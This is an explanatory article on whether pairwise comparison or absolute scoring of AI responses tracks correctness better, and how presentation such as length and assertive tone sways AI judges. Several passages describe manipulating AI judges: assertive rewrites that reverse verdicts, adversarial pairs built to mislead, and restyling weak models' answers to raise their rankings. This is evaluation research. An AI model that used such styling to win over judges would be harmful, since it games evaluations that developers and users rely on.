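# Pairwise Comparison and Absolute Scoring of AI Responses: Presentation and Correctness

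## The two formats and what it means for a label to follow correctness

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions that no automatic test can grade, so developers collect judgments of the answers. A model receives a *prompt* (a question or an instruction) and returns a *response*. A *rater* reads the response and records a *label*, such as a number or a choice. The rater can be a person or a second language model, called an *AI judge*.

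Labels come mostly in two formats. In *absolute scoring*, the rater grades each response separately, on a numbered scale (often called a Likert scale) or as pass or fail. In *pairwise comparison*, the rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, sometimes with a tie allowed. In both formats, raters react to *presentation* as well as substance. Presentation means length, formatting, confident tone and other features that can change while the substance stays the same. Researchers disagree about which format gives presentation more weight and which produces labels that follow correctness more closely.

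The disagreement matters because developers use labels both to evaluate models and to train them. In evaluation, labels help developers decide which of several models is best, or whether a new one is fit for release. In training, developers commonly fit a *reward model*, which learns to predict raters' labels, and use its predictions to adjust a language model or to select among its responses. The training formula depends on the format of the labels. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used both formats for training and evaluation. Human annotators and an AI judge scored single responses from 1 to 7, considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. They also compared pairs of responses, answering "response 1", "response 2" or "equal". The study then used the AI judge's labels to train two sets of reward models, one per format, and raters evaluated the results in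 both formats.

### One question, three pairs

Suppose a user asks in what year the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War. One model correctly replies "1648" and nothing else. Another writes several confident paragraphs about the negotiations and wrongly concludes that the delegates signed the peace in 1658.

On a 1–7 scale, a rater who knows the date might give the short answer a 5, since it is correct but bare, and the long one a 2. A rater who does not know the date might give them a 4 and a 6. A pass-fail verdict should come out as a pass for the short answer and a fail for the long one, and in a side-by-side choice the short answer should win. Small changes to the two answers produce pairs of a quite different kind:

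| Pair | Short answer | Long, confident answer | Correct verdicts (short, long) | Choice that follows correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong | "1648" | ends in 1648's rival, 1658 | pass, fail | the short answer |
| Both right | "1648" | ends in 1648 | pass, pass | none |
| Both wrong | "1658" | ends in 1658 | fail, fail | none |

Only the top row is a *decidable pair*, meaning a pair in which one answer is right and the other wrong. In the other two rows, correctness gives no reason to prefer either answer, so the choice has to depend on something else, which need not be a bias. When both answers are right, for example, a reader may sensibly want the one that explains who signed what. Pairs like those in the bottom two rows are common. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had AI judges compare answers to questions from five standard benchmarks, and in almost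 60% of the pairs both answers were right or both were wrong.

A decidable pair can also mislead. If we swap the dates, so that the long answer ends in 1648 and the short one reads "1658", a rater who rewards only length will choose correctly. Pairs show what a rater is responding to only when presentation and correctness favor different answers.

### What the rater sees and what the rater answers

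Switching from scores to comparisons usually changes both the presentation and the task. The responses can appear together (*joint presentation*) or one at a time (*separate presentation*), and the task can be to score them or to choose between them. Presentation and task can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

Absolute scoring ordinarily combines separate presentation with a score. The rater sees "1648", grades it, and sees the long answer on another screen or not at all. Pairwise comparison ordinarily combines joint presentation with a choice. A rater can also see both answers side by side and grade each one. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators read pairs of stories in random left-right order and scored each story from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The paper calls this "pointwise evaluation", a term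 that elsewhere usually implies that the rater saw one response alone. A rater can also read one answer, then read the other with the first no longer visible, and then choose.

Most head-to-head tests of the formats use only the two ordinary forms. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges either one response to score from 1 to 7 or two responses to label A, B or tie. If the judges behave differently in the two conditions, this design cannot show whether the cause is seeing the rival answer or being asked to choose. This matters in practice because if seeing both answers causes the problem, side-by-side scoring will have it too.

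Researchers also turn scores into choices after collecting them. Bansal and colleagues did this to compare the formats, counting a 5 for one response and a 4 for another as a choice of the first. The rater never made that choice, so it belongs with scoring even if it is recorded as a pairwise choice.

The criterion given to judges also varies. Remeli and Hardt asked judges which answer they were more confident was correct. Tripathi and colleagues, in one of their two datasets, told judges to assess only whether a response followed formatting instructions. Public voting sites tend to ask only which answer is better. A voter who picks the long Westphalia answer has made a mistake if asked which answer is correct, but may only have expressed a taste if asked which one they prefer.

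### Measuring sensitivity to presentation

Tripathi and colleagues define a *distractor feature* as a change to a response that doesn't affect how well it meets the stated criterion. For instance, they instructed a language model to rewrite responses to sound more assertive but keep any factual errors. If the judgment changes after such a rewrite, presentation caused the change. The *flip rate* is the share of judgments that reverse.

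Flip rates are easy to understand but hard to compare across formats, because a coarse scale can hide a real preference. A rater who slightly prefers the assertive version may still give both versions a 5. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of AI judges that grade speech, one judge gave recordings the same average score whether or not the experimenters had raised the volume, but favored the louder version about 59% of the time in direct comparisons. A flip rate based on its scores would not have shown this preference.

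A more exact definition uses weights. Let $q$ stand for the quality of a response, here its correctness, and $p$ for its presentation. A score is then

$$s = a\,q + b\,p + u + \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the weights on quality and presentation, $u$ is the rater's personal offset (some raters are generous, others strict) and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. For a choice between responses A and B,

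$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(q_A - q_B) + \beta\,(p_A - p_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, and large positive numbers approach 100%. Comparing $b$ with $\beta$ directly would be meaningless, since scores come in points and choices in probabilities. The ratios $b/a$ and $\beta/\alpha$ have no such problem. Each gives the amount of quality that one unit of presentation can offset. **Comparison is more sensitive to presentation than scoring exactly when $\beta/\alpha$ is larger than $b/a$.**

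The offset $u$ appears only in the score. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) reports that in tests of image quality, scales differ between people, and even for one person on different days. Aligning the scores from seven sessions of one well-known image dataset took eight further experiments. A choice avoids this problem because the same person judges both items at the same moment. The offset also cancels if one rater scores both responses with constant strictness, but it acts as extra noise if different raters score them.

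Noise and weights are different, but an invented example shows how easily one can be mistaken for the other. Let a correct answer have $q = 1$ and a wrong one $q = 0$, and let a short, bare answer have $p = 0$ and a long, confident one $p = 1$. Under scoring, let $a = 1.6$, $b = 0.4$ and the offset be 3. The short correct answer averages 4.6 points and the long wrong one 3.4. If each score also has a random error of about 1.6 points, the short answer scores higher with a probability of roughly $\sigma(1.2/1.25)$, or 72%. Under comparison, let $\alpha = 4$ and consider two values of $\beta$.

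| Format | Presentation weight ÷ quality weight | Short right answer beats long wrong one | Long answer wins when both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, converted to choices | 0.25 | 72% | 58% |
| Comparison, $\beta = 1$ | 0.25 | 95% | 73% |
| Comparison, $\beta = 2.4$ | 0.60 | 83% | 92% |

With $\beta = 1$, the rater cares about presentation as much as under scoring, but the long answer's win rate on equally correct pairs climbs from 58% to 73%. This rise comes entirely from lower noise, which makes the rater express the same mild preference more consistently. With $\beta = 2.4$, the relative weight of presentation more than doubles, yet the rater still picks the right answer more often under comparison than under scoring. So a format can be both more biased toward presentation and more accurate. The wrong answer wins most of these decidable pairs only when $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$.

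The ratio may not depend on the format at all. If raters form the same impressions either way, and a choice only records which impression was stronger, then subtracting one score from the other gives the choice equation with both weights divided by the same number. Psychology offers some reason to doubt this. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* describes experiments on options with two attributes, such as price and quality. People favored the option that was better on the more important attribute more often when they chose than when they did "matching", which means naming the value that would make two options equally good. Rating scales fell in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* explains the effect by the goal of the task. A prominent attribute, meaning the most important or most salient one, gains weight when people try to tell options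 apart. These two meanings give opposite predictions for the Westphalia pair, where the date is the most important difference but a reader notices the length first.

### From many choices to one number per model

A single choice concerns two responses, but developers usually want to know about whole models. The standard tool for getting from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets

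$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}} = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

The chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their strengths. A model that wins three comparisons in four has a strength about 1.1 higher than its opponent's. Fitting means finding the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. Because only gaps matter, adding 10 to every strength changes nothing, so the zero point has to be set by convention. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk work mainly with Thurstone's model, which is older and uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. They regard the difference as minor.

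The choice equation with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is a Bradley-Terry model with strength split into quality and presentation. Public "arenas", websites where visitors vote between two anonymous models, use a similar extension called style control. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), human visitors voted on pairs of answers shown side by side, and the fitted formula included model strengths and differences in length, headers, list items and bold text. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. But after accounting for the other style features and the models' strengths, the estimated weight on length was small enough to be compatible with zero in the study's first stage and clearly positive in the second.

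Even a well-estimated style weight is not quite $\beta$. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted the same kind of formula to about 137,000 human votes from a French government arena and warned that a longer answer may be more complete. Controlling for length can then remove real quality along with the bias. They compared the adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjustment made the rankings reflect capability better. Arena votes also lack matching scores, so they can show that presentation matters in comparisons, but not whether it matters more there than in absolute scoring.

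### Four senses of following correctness

A label can follow correctness in one respect and lose it in another. Four properties need separate names.

*Verdict accuracy* is the share of single responses that the rater correctly marks as right or wrong. It requires a pass-fail label, or a score with a cut-off. *Pair accuracy* is the share of decidable pairs in which the right answer wins. *Ranking accuracy* is how closely the ranking of models matches how often each is right. *Adequacy* is whether the label shows that a response is good enough, by a standard that stays the same across prompts. Adequacy is close to verdict accuracy, but the two can differ when a rater is lenient. A rater who passes every plausible date has poor verdict accuracy, but their 1–7 scores may still reflect a usable standard once a developer moves the cut-off.

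Ties can lower the accuracy of scores on pairs even when the scores rarely favor the wrong response. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five AI judges on 403 pairs in which one response used a user's personal history appropriately and the other did not. Scores from 1 to 5 favored the right response in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and favored the wrong response in only about 1%. Direct comparison chose the right response in 89.0% of pairs and the wrong one in 11%. Comparison therefore has the better pair accuracy here, since scoring would reach only about 81% if a coin toss settled the ties. But scoring favored the wrong response far less often, so a developer who can discard ties might reasonably prefer it. Neither format showed whether the faulty response had used the history too much or too little.

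Scores can also look accurate across a whole dataset but fail when a developer needs to choose between responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had an AI judge score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts on which all the responses were good or all were poor. Using the scores to pick the best of the four responses achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect selector would have made over a random one. The reference scores measured general quality, not factual correctness, but the same problem could arise with facts. A judge could give high scores to answers about the Thirty Years' War because such answers are usually right, yet fail to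 identify which of two dates is correct.

Judge errors affect rankings less than individual verdicts, because rankings average over many judgments. Remeli and Hardt tested a fairly weak AI judge on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. When the judge marked single answers as correct or incorrect, the resulting ranking put 38% of model pairs in the wrong order by true accuracy. When it compared answers and a Bradley-Terry model combined the results, the figure was 20%. Averaging helps most when the judge's mistakes affect all models equally. If the judge favors long, confident answers and only one model habitually writes them, that model has an advantage in every comparison, and adding more comparisons will not remove it.

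Comparisons can't show whether a model is adequate, however many are collected, because the strengths estimated from them have no natural zero. Three models that are wrong about most treaties can have the same gaps between them as three that are nearly always right. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a version of this problem with human experts who judged the same paintings in both formats. Their comparisons gave an order within each category of painting, but in arbitrary units that did not carry over to other categories.

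Some arenas let voters reject both answers but count that vote as a tie. In Huang and colleagues' first stage, 129 of 1,291 accepted votes were for "both are bad", and the rating formula counted each of them as half a win for each side. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people play and compare two games built by AI agents, follows the same rule. A voter who rejects two answers that both give 1658 therefore affects the ratings in exactly the same way as a voter who cannot choose between two correct answers.

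## The view that side-by-side comparison magnifies surface differences

Critics of pairwise comparison point to pairs like the two Westphalia answers that both correctly give 1648. When two responses are this close in substance, they argue, the visible difference is style, but the rater still has to pick a winner. A rater who grades one answer at a time can give it credit for the correct date and never has to decide which answer sounds better.

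A stronger version of the argument covers pairs that do differ in substance. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) imagine an interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for a research engineering job. Bob may have the better technical skills, but Alice speaks more fluently. Fluency is the easier difference to notice when the interviewer compares the two, and the interviewer may hire Alice because of it. An interviewer who assessed Bob alone would have no more fluent speaker to compare him with. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological experiments from the 1970s in which people simplified complicated choices by attending to only part of the information.

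If comparison only leads raters to settle near-ties by style, as the weaker version claims, it produces arbitrary labels where no correct label exists, and developers can limit this by allowing ties. If it also gives style more weight relative to substance, as the stronger version claims, it produces wrong labels. In the earlier notation, the weaker version requires only a positive $\beta$, while the stronger one requires $\beta/\alpha$ to exceed $b/a$.

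### Confident rewrites and reversed verdicts

Tripathi and colleagues tested the argument on four AI judges with open weights, which anyone can download and run. They used Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion), and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (3 billion and 72 billion). They left out OpenAI's GPT models, partly because GPT models had written or edited the test responses and partly because they strongly favored responses based on position. Open weights also let the researchers read the probability a judge assigned to each possible verdict. They ran every comparison in both orders and combined the results so that any bias toward the first response would largely cancel.

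That precaution matters because order is a surface feature that only comparison has. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, tested five grading formats with three AI judges and found that in both comparative formats the judges favored one slot over the other, though which slot depended on the judge.

Tripathi and colleagues used three kinds of rewrite. An *assertive* rewrite sounds authoritative, a *prolix* one uses longer and denser wording, and a *sycophantic* one is exceptionally polite and agreeable. One test question is how many people boarded a bus at the terminal, given how many got on and off at later stops. The answer is 38, but the original response gives 15. The assertive version reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal." The prolix version gives the same wrong number after a "meticulous examination of the conditions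 delineated".

The bus question comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, with responses from six early language models. For each pair of responses, the researchers recorded which one the judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the loser, and asked the judge again. If the judge now preferred the rewritten loser, they counted a flip. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the responses side by side and in about 9% when it scored each one separately.

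For a second dataset, they wanted pairs that were equal by an objective check. They wrote 400 prompts, each combining a simple question with three formatting rules, such as a required keyword or a fixed number of paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote a response that obeyed all three rules and then restyled it. They told the judges to assess only the formatting and to ignore length. The comparison prompt also allowed the judges to declare a tie, which was the correct verdict, but they almost never did.

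| Judge | Flips on MT-Bench, scoring | Flips on MT-Bench, comparison | Ties on equal pairs, scoring | Ties on equal pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Larger judges did no better than small ones, and the kind of rewrite hardly mattered. Averaged over the judges, comparisons flipped for 35.5% of assertive rewrites, 35.2% of prolix ones and 34.9% of sycophantic ones. These similar rates are a little odd, since the three styles have little in common. The study doesn't describe a neutral rewrite, in which o3-mini would rephrase the losing response without adding any of the three. Without one, we can't tell how many flips come from the distractors and how many from a newer model rewriting an older model's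 prose.

Chance probably explains only a small part of the 35%. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave the same 29 pairs of responses to two small OpenAI judges 50 times each, changing only the order. At the judges' default level of randomness, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same pair. With randomness set to zero, the averages were 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. These lower figures are the better comparison because Tripathi and colleagues read probabilities directly and combined both orders.

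Some of the pairs that the study treats as equal may not be. In one printed example, the response must say whether the Arctic is very cold for most of the year without using the words "yes" or "no". The plain response follows this rule, but the assertive version breaks it with the phrases "no place for the faint of heart" and "NO REAL WARMTH". A judge that chose the assertive version made a worse mistake than the study counts, and a judge that gave both versions the same score also made a mistake. One example doesn't show how many of the 400 prompts have this fault.

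The most direct test of the stronger claim examined whether an assertive style could outweigh compliance with formatting rules. GPT-4 wrote inferior responses that broke one, two or all three of the rules. The researchers then rewrote these in an assertive style and left the compliant response plain. Before the rewrite, the two larger judges could usually identify the compliant response by either comparing or scoring, most easily when the other response broke several rules. After the rewrite, their comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the inferior response broke only one or two rules, but their scores remained about as accurate as before. Since each pair had a correct verdict, style was producing wrong labels and not just arbitrary ones.

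Tripathi and colleagues then tried to exploit the weakness. They ranked the six MT-Bench models by Elo rating, which is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model, once using comparisons and once using converted scores. They then made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models in each ranking more assertive and ranked everything again. Under comparison, the three lowest, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, rose considerably. Under scoring, the three lowest moved less, but that ranking was doubtful to begin with because they were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and, surprisingly, GPT-4, which most people would have called the strongest of the six.

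A smaller experiment in the same paper measured how often a judge gave circular verdicts, preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. Llama 3 8B did this in 10.8% of samples and Llama 3 70B in 7.6%. Critics of comparison would expect circular verdicts if each pairing draws attention to whatever differs between its two responses. Random errors would also produce some, so the result is weak support for the critics' view.

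### Responses designed to mislead

Jeong and colleagues examined the question using LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs that other researchers had designed to mislead judges. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other does not but looks better. Five AI judges either chose between the two responses or scored each separately on a five-point scale, and both prompts stressed following the instruction. The scores were averages weighted by the probability of each grade, so they could fall between whole numbers.

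| Judge | Accuracy of separate scores | Accuracy of comparisons | Lead of scoring, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 48.6% | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 1.9 |

Every judge was more accurate when scoring responses separately than when comparing them, but the widest gap, GPT-3.5 Turbo's, is not the best evidence that comparison magnifies surface differences. When comparing, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the misleading response nearly two times in three, so its accuracy was clearly below the 50% expected by chance. Its separate scores were about as accurate as chance. Scores with the same bias as the comparisons but much more noise would produce a similar result, because noise pulls any accuracy toward 50%.

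The results for GPT-4o mini are clearer evidence. Its scores were right 78% of the time and its comparisons 68%. Extra noise in the scores doesn't explain this gap, because it would have made them less accurate than the comparisons. Noisier comparisons could in principle explain it, but on two other datasets in the same paper this judge's comparisons were more accurate than its scores. So the judge very likely weighed style and substance differently when it saw both responses.

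For GPT-4o, the strongest judge, the lead is about six pairs out of 319. The Llama figure is also less certain than it looks, because a later table in the paper lists the accuracy of that judge's comparisons as 61.4%.

Jeong and colleagues also had judges write down the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing. They read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the inferior response. They argue that the judges could see the flaw but discounted it because of the comparison. However, a judge told to list weaknesses will list some for every response, and a correct item may not have affected the decision. The researchers assessed the explanations themselves and warn that their focus on the inferior response's flaws may affect the reliability of the analysis.

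In one of their cases, which illustrates the proposed mechanism, the prompt is a request for an example of artificial intelligence. One response lists many uses, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the other describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the list for its breadth when it compared the two, but when it assessed the list alone, it criticized it for giving several examples when the prompt called for one.

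Reasoning during the comparison did not fix the problem. Writing out strengths and weaknesses first lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.9% to 83.1% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 63.0%. It helped only two of the six judges in that test, each by less than two percentage points. Assessing each response separately before choosing, which is the idea behind the paper's method, PREPAIR, helped most of the judges.

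The result reversed on ordinary responses. Jeong and colleagues measured how often five judges agreed with 1,131 human judgments of MT-Bench responses. Four of the judges agreed more often when comparing responses than when scoring them. GPT-4o, for example, agreed 52% of the time when scoring and 69% when comparing. Only Llama 3.1 8B did better when scoring, by 12.6 points. Jeong and colleagues therefore don't recommend scoring everywhere. They say that if Alice and Bob speak equally well, seeing the two together helps the interviewer.

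### Louder and richer recordings

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* found a similar split between the formats among AI judges of speech. Its experimenters made copies of 80 computer-generated sentences, 6 decibels louder but otherwise identical. All five judges that could compare recordings favored the louder copy, at rates between 54% and 62%. Absolute scores were inconsistent. One judge scored the louder copies slightly higher, while the scores from the two Google Gemini models did not differ significantly between versions.

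The wording of the speech had a larger effect. In 149 pairs of recordings with the same meaning, one concise and the other more richly worded, the judges preferred the richer version 71% of the time. Length alone didn't explain this preference, since the concise recording won only 41% of the time against its original when the experimenters padded it with silence, and 46% when they repeated its words. Separate scores showed no consistent advantage for richer wording.

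Fifteen human listeners judged 60 of the study's pairs. They favored the louder clip 61% of the time, slightly more than the AI judges did. They favored richer wording 55% of the time, which was not a clear preference. The listeners only compared clips and did not score them individually, so their answers cannot show whether loudness affects people more in one format than in the other.

Emotional delivery affected separate scoring as well as pairwise comparison. Four of the five judges that graded these recordings separately gave significantly different scores to the same sentence depending on whether the actor sounded neutral, happy, sad or angry.

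The study describes comparison as making shortcuts *more visible* and calls the scores "weak or resolution-limited", which is a different explanation from magnification. In one test, the experimenters added a second of silence to each end of a recording. One judge's scores hardly changed, yet in comparisons it chose the padded version only 7% of the time. Evidently the judge could detect the silence, but its scores didn't reflect it.

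### What a coarse scale can hide

The same explanation might account for the low flip rates and frequent ties in the text experiments. Suppose a judge forms an exact impression of each response, adds 0.4 points for confident style and then rounds to a whole number. Two equally good responses, one plain and one styled, will get different scores only if a rounding boundary falls in the 0.4-point gap between them. If impressions fall evenly between whole numbers, that happens for 40% of pairs, and the other 60% tie. If the judge instead has to choose between the two responses, and does so without noise, it will pick the styled one every time, although the bias is still 0.4 points.

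The same invented judge gives quite different results in the three kinds of test that researchers have used.

| Test | Whole-number scores | Unrounded scores, or noiseless choices |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are equal: the styled one comes out ahead | 40% | 100% |
| The styled one was 0.3 points behind before restyling: it goes from behind to ahead | never | always |
| The styled one is a full point worse: the better one still comes out ahead | 60% | 100% |

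With whole-number scores, flips are even harder to detect than broken ties. A bonus of less than one point can raise a rounded score by at most one step, so a response that starts at least one step behind can tie the other response but never overtake it.

AI judges' scores are coarse, even on long scales. When Gondara and colleagues had three judges score 15,406 responses, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores cluster near the top of the scale. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B scored the response that GPT-4 preferred higher in 50.1% of pairs and higher or equal in 92.6%, so over 40% of the pairs tied.

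*TrustJudge* (2025) explains how recording a single grade loses information. A judge might give one response a 55% probability of deserving a 5 and a 45% probability of deserving a 4, and give another response 95% and 5%. The most probable grade is 5 in both cases, so the usual procedure records a tie. Weighting the grades by probability would instead give averages of 4.55 and 4.95.

Rounding hides real differences in quality along with differences in style. In a test of 7,000 response pairs, Landesberg found that GPT-5's separate scores tied 59.8% of the time and its comparisons tied 3.9% of the time. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores tied although reference scores favored one response, and the comparisons matched the reference in 78.5% of those cases. The reference scores only approximate quality and may share some of the judge's biases, but if they measure anything besides style,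 comparisons based on style alone would be unlikely to match them that often.

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) also reports that scoring was insensitive to an intended change, in this case adjusting a model to emphasize particular values in its responses. Comparisons favored the adjusted responses 55–65% of the time, while scores from 0 to 10 had almost no relation to the strength of the adjustment.

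Yagubyan draws the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern. His two judges gave competing responses average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 and still picked winners, which he calls "spurious certainty". His figures suggest that many of the differences were real but small. The two responses to a question typically differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. With 50 gradings per response and a typical spread of 0.6 points, chance would usually produce a gap of about 0.1. He used a significance test to check whether one model's responses scored higher across all the questions together. Such a test could show no overall difference even if every pair had a real winner, as long as the wins were split evenly between the models.

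How far the objection applies to Tripathi and colleagues' results depends on how they calculated scores, which their paper leaves unclear. It defines a score as a whole number from 1 to 7, but it also describes a weighted average over the probabilities of all seven grades, which would give values such as 5.73. It defines ties as identical scores. Two different texts would almost never get identical weighted averages, yet 85–93% of the pairs tied. The researchers presumably rounded at some point, but they state no rule for it.

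The tie rates are therefore poor evidence that scoring ignores style. A second weakness is that every response in that test was meant to obey all three rules and deserve a 7, and a style bonus cannot raise a score already at the top of the scale. The flip rates are harder to assess. If the underlying scores were rounded, a modest bias could hardly have produced any flips. If they were unrounded, 9% and 35% are directly comparable and the objection fails for that test.

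The test with confident but non-compliant responses is stronger evidence for this view. If comparison had only revealed a bias that rounding concealed, choices would have been at least as accurate as scores, as with the invented judge, which gets 100% by choosing and 60% by scoring. Tripathi and colleagues found that choices were less accurate. Random errors in the comparisons could also lower their accuracy, but those errors would have appeared before the rewrite too, when comparisons performed well. The most likely explanation is that the judge gave assertive wording more weight relative to compliance when it saw both responses. The evidence covers two judges and one distractor, and the paper describes the accuracies in words and a bar chart without discussing exact figures, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

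Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores on MT-Bench, and the frequent ties may have lowered the accuracy of scoring. Their results on misleading pairs don't have this problem because they used weighted scores there. To check the effect of ties, they also used weighted scores on 358 more pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that allows no ties. Comparison still did better than scoring for all four judges, by 3.6 to 12.3 points. Rounding therefore doesn't explain the advantage of scoring on misleading pairs, and it explains at most part of the advantage of comparison on ordinary pairs.

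### Judges of 2026

The text judges in these two experiments are several generations old, and Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that the problem shrinks as judges improve. Tests from 2026 also suggest this, although individual models differ a great deal.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) measured how strongly AI judges prefer the longer response when the extra length is filler. A score of zero means no preference, and a positive score means a preference for the longer response. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest preference, at +0.44, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at +0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter response at −0.12. Llama 3.3 70B is also one of the four judges Tripathi and colleagues used, so its unusual susceptibility may explain some of the high flip rate they found.

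*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in pairwise comparisons on MT-Bench. All 21 of its judges, including recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored below 0.011 on its measure of the bias. The paper used one set of instructions and one way of measuring length, and it warns against concluding that the bias has disappeared. Its pairs were also a weaker test than deliberately padded ones, since the longer of two ordinary responses may deserve to win.

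Newer judges also seem resistant to length bias when they score answers separately. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), models including Claude Sonnet 5 scored answers against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain, and the longest answers gained no advantage. But this result may owe more to the rubric than to the separate presentation.

None of these three results shows which format is more sensitive, because each covers only one format. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and includes 500 pairs with a padded response, but it also uses only comparisons. The speech study tested a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in both formats on the same recordings, but its findings about loudness may not apply to confident prose. A test with current judges would need to repeat Tripathi and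 colleagues' experiment pitting style against compliance, with unrounded scores and a neutral rewrite.

### What the experiments count as correct

The strongest results for this view concern whether a response follows instructions. A judge can check for a required keyword or a single example by reading the response, but checking whether the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648 requires outside knowledge. A judge without that knowledge might rely on confident tone in either format, and the gap between the formats could be wider or narrower than it is for keywords. Tripathi and colleagues name factual accuracy as a subject for further work. Questions with known answers, such as those Remeli and Hardt used, test factual accuracy directly.

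MT-Bench can't show which format finds the correct answer more often, even though some of its questions have right answers, because its answer key consists of choices that people made between pairs of responses. If those people liked long, confident responses, an AI judge that favors the same qualities will agree with them more often, and probably most often when it also compares pairs. The 69% that GPT-4o reached by comparison therefore measures agreement with human preference, and its lower figure for scoring does not establish that the scores were wrong. Tripathi and colleagues' flip rates on MT-Bench measure how often the judge departed from its own earlier verdict, which may have been mistaken, and don't use the human key.

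Raina and colleagues (2024) found absolute scoring more vulnerable than comparison to deliberately inserted text. In the experiments above, absolute scoring was better at resisting the effects of tone, padding and polish, in responses that still read as ordinary answers.

All the flip rates and accuracy figures in the two text experiments come from AI judges, not human raters. The story of Alice and Bob and the older psychological studies behind it, however, are about people. An AI judge that scores a response sees only that response, whereas a person who grades twenty answers in an afternoon remembers the earlier ones and may compare them without being asked to.

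## The view that comparison gives more accurate labels than scoring

Defenders of pairwise comparison argue that people are bad at scoring responses consistently but good at telling which of two is better. They claim that raters use scales differently, so a score partly reflects who gave it, and that even a single rater judges differences in quality more precisely than absolute quality. A teacher who grades essays one at a time, for example, has to remember what a 5 looks like from the first essay to the last, and every other teacher grading the same batch has to use the same standard.

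### From Thurstone's law to school essays

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment in 1927. In its most common form, each item $i$ has a true quality $w_i$, and a person who compares two items perceives the difference between them plus a random error:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_A - w_B}{\sigma_o}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_o$ is the typical size of the error, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a number into a probability much as the logistic function does. The better item wins 84% of the time if the gap in quality equals $\sigma_o$, and 60% of the time if the gap is a quarter of $\sigma_o$.

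The law of comparative judgment estimates how far apart two essays are in quality from how often judges choose one over the other. This works because judges often mistake which of two similar essays is better, but rarely do so when the essays are very different. If they always picked the better essay, their choices would give only the order of the essays, not the distances between them.

Schools and examination boards use the method and call it *comparative judgment*. Examiners repeatedly pick the better of two pieces of work, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into a score for each piece. *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?* (2024) makes the usual case for it, which is that choosing is more intuitive than marking against a rubric and the resulting scores are highly reliable. The main drawback is the number of possible pairs, which reaches 4,950 for 100 essays.

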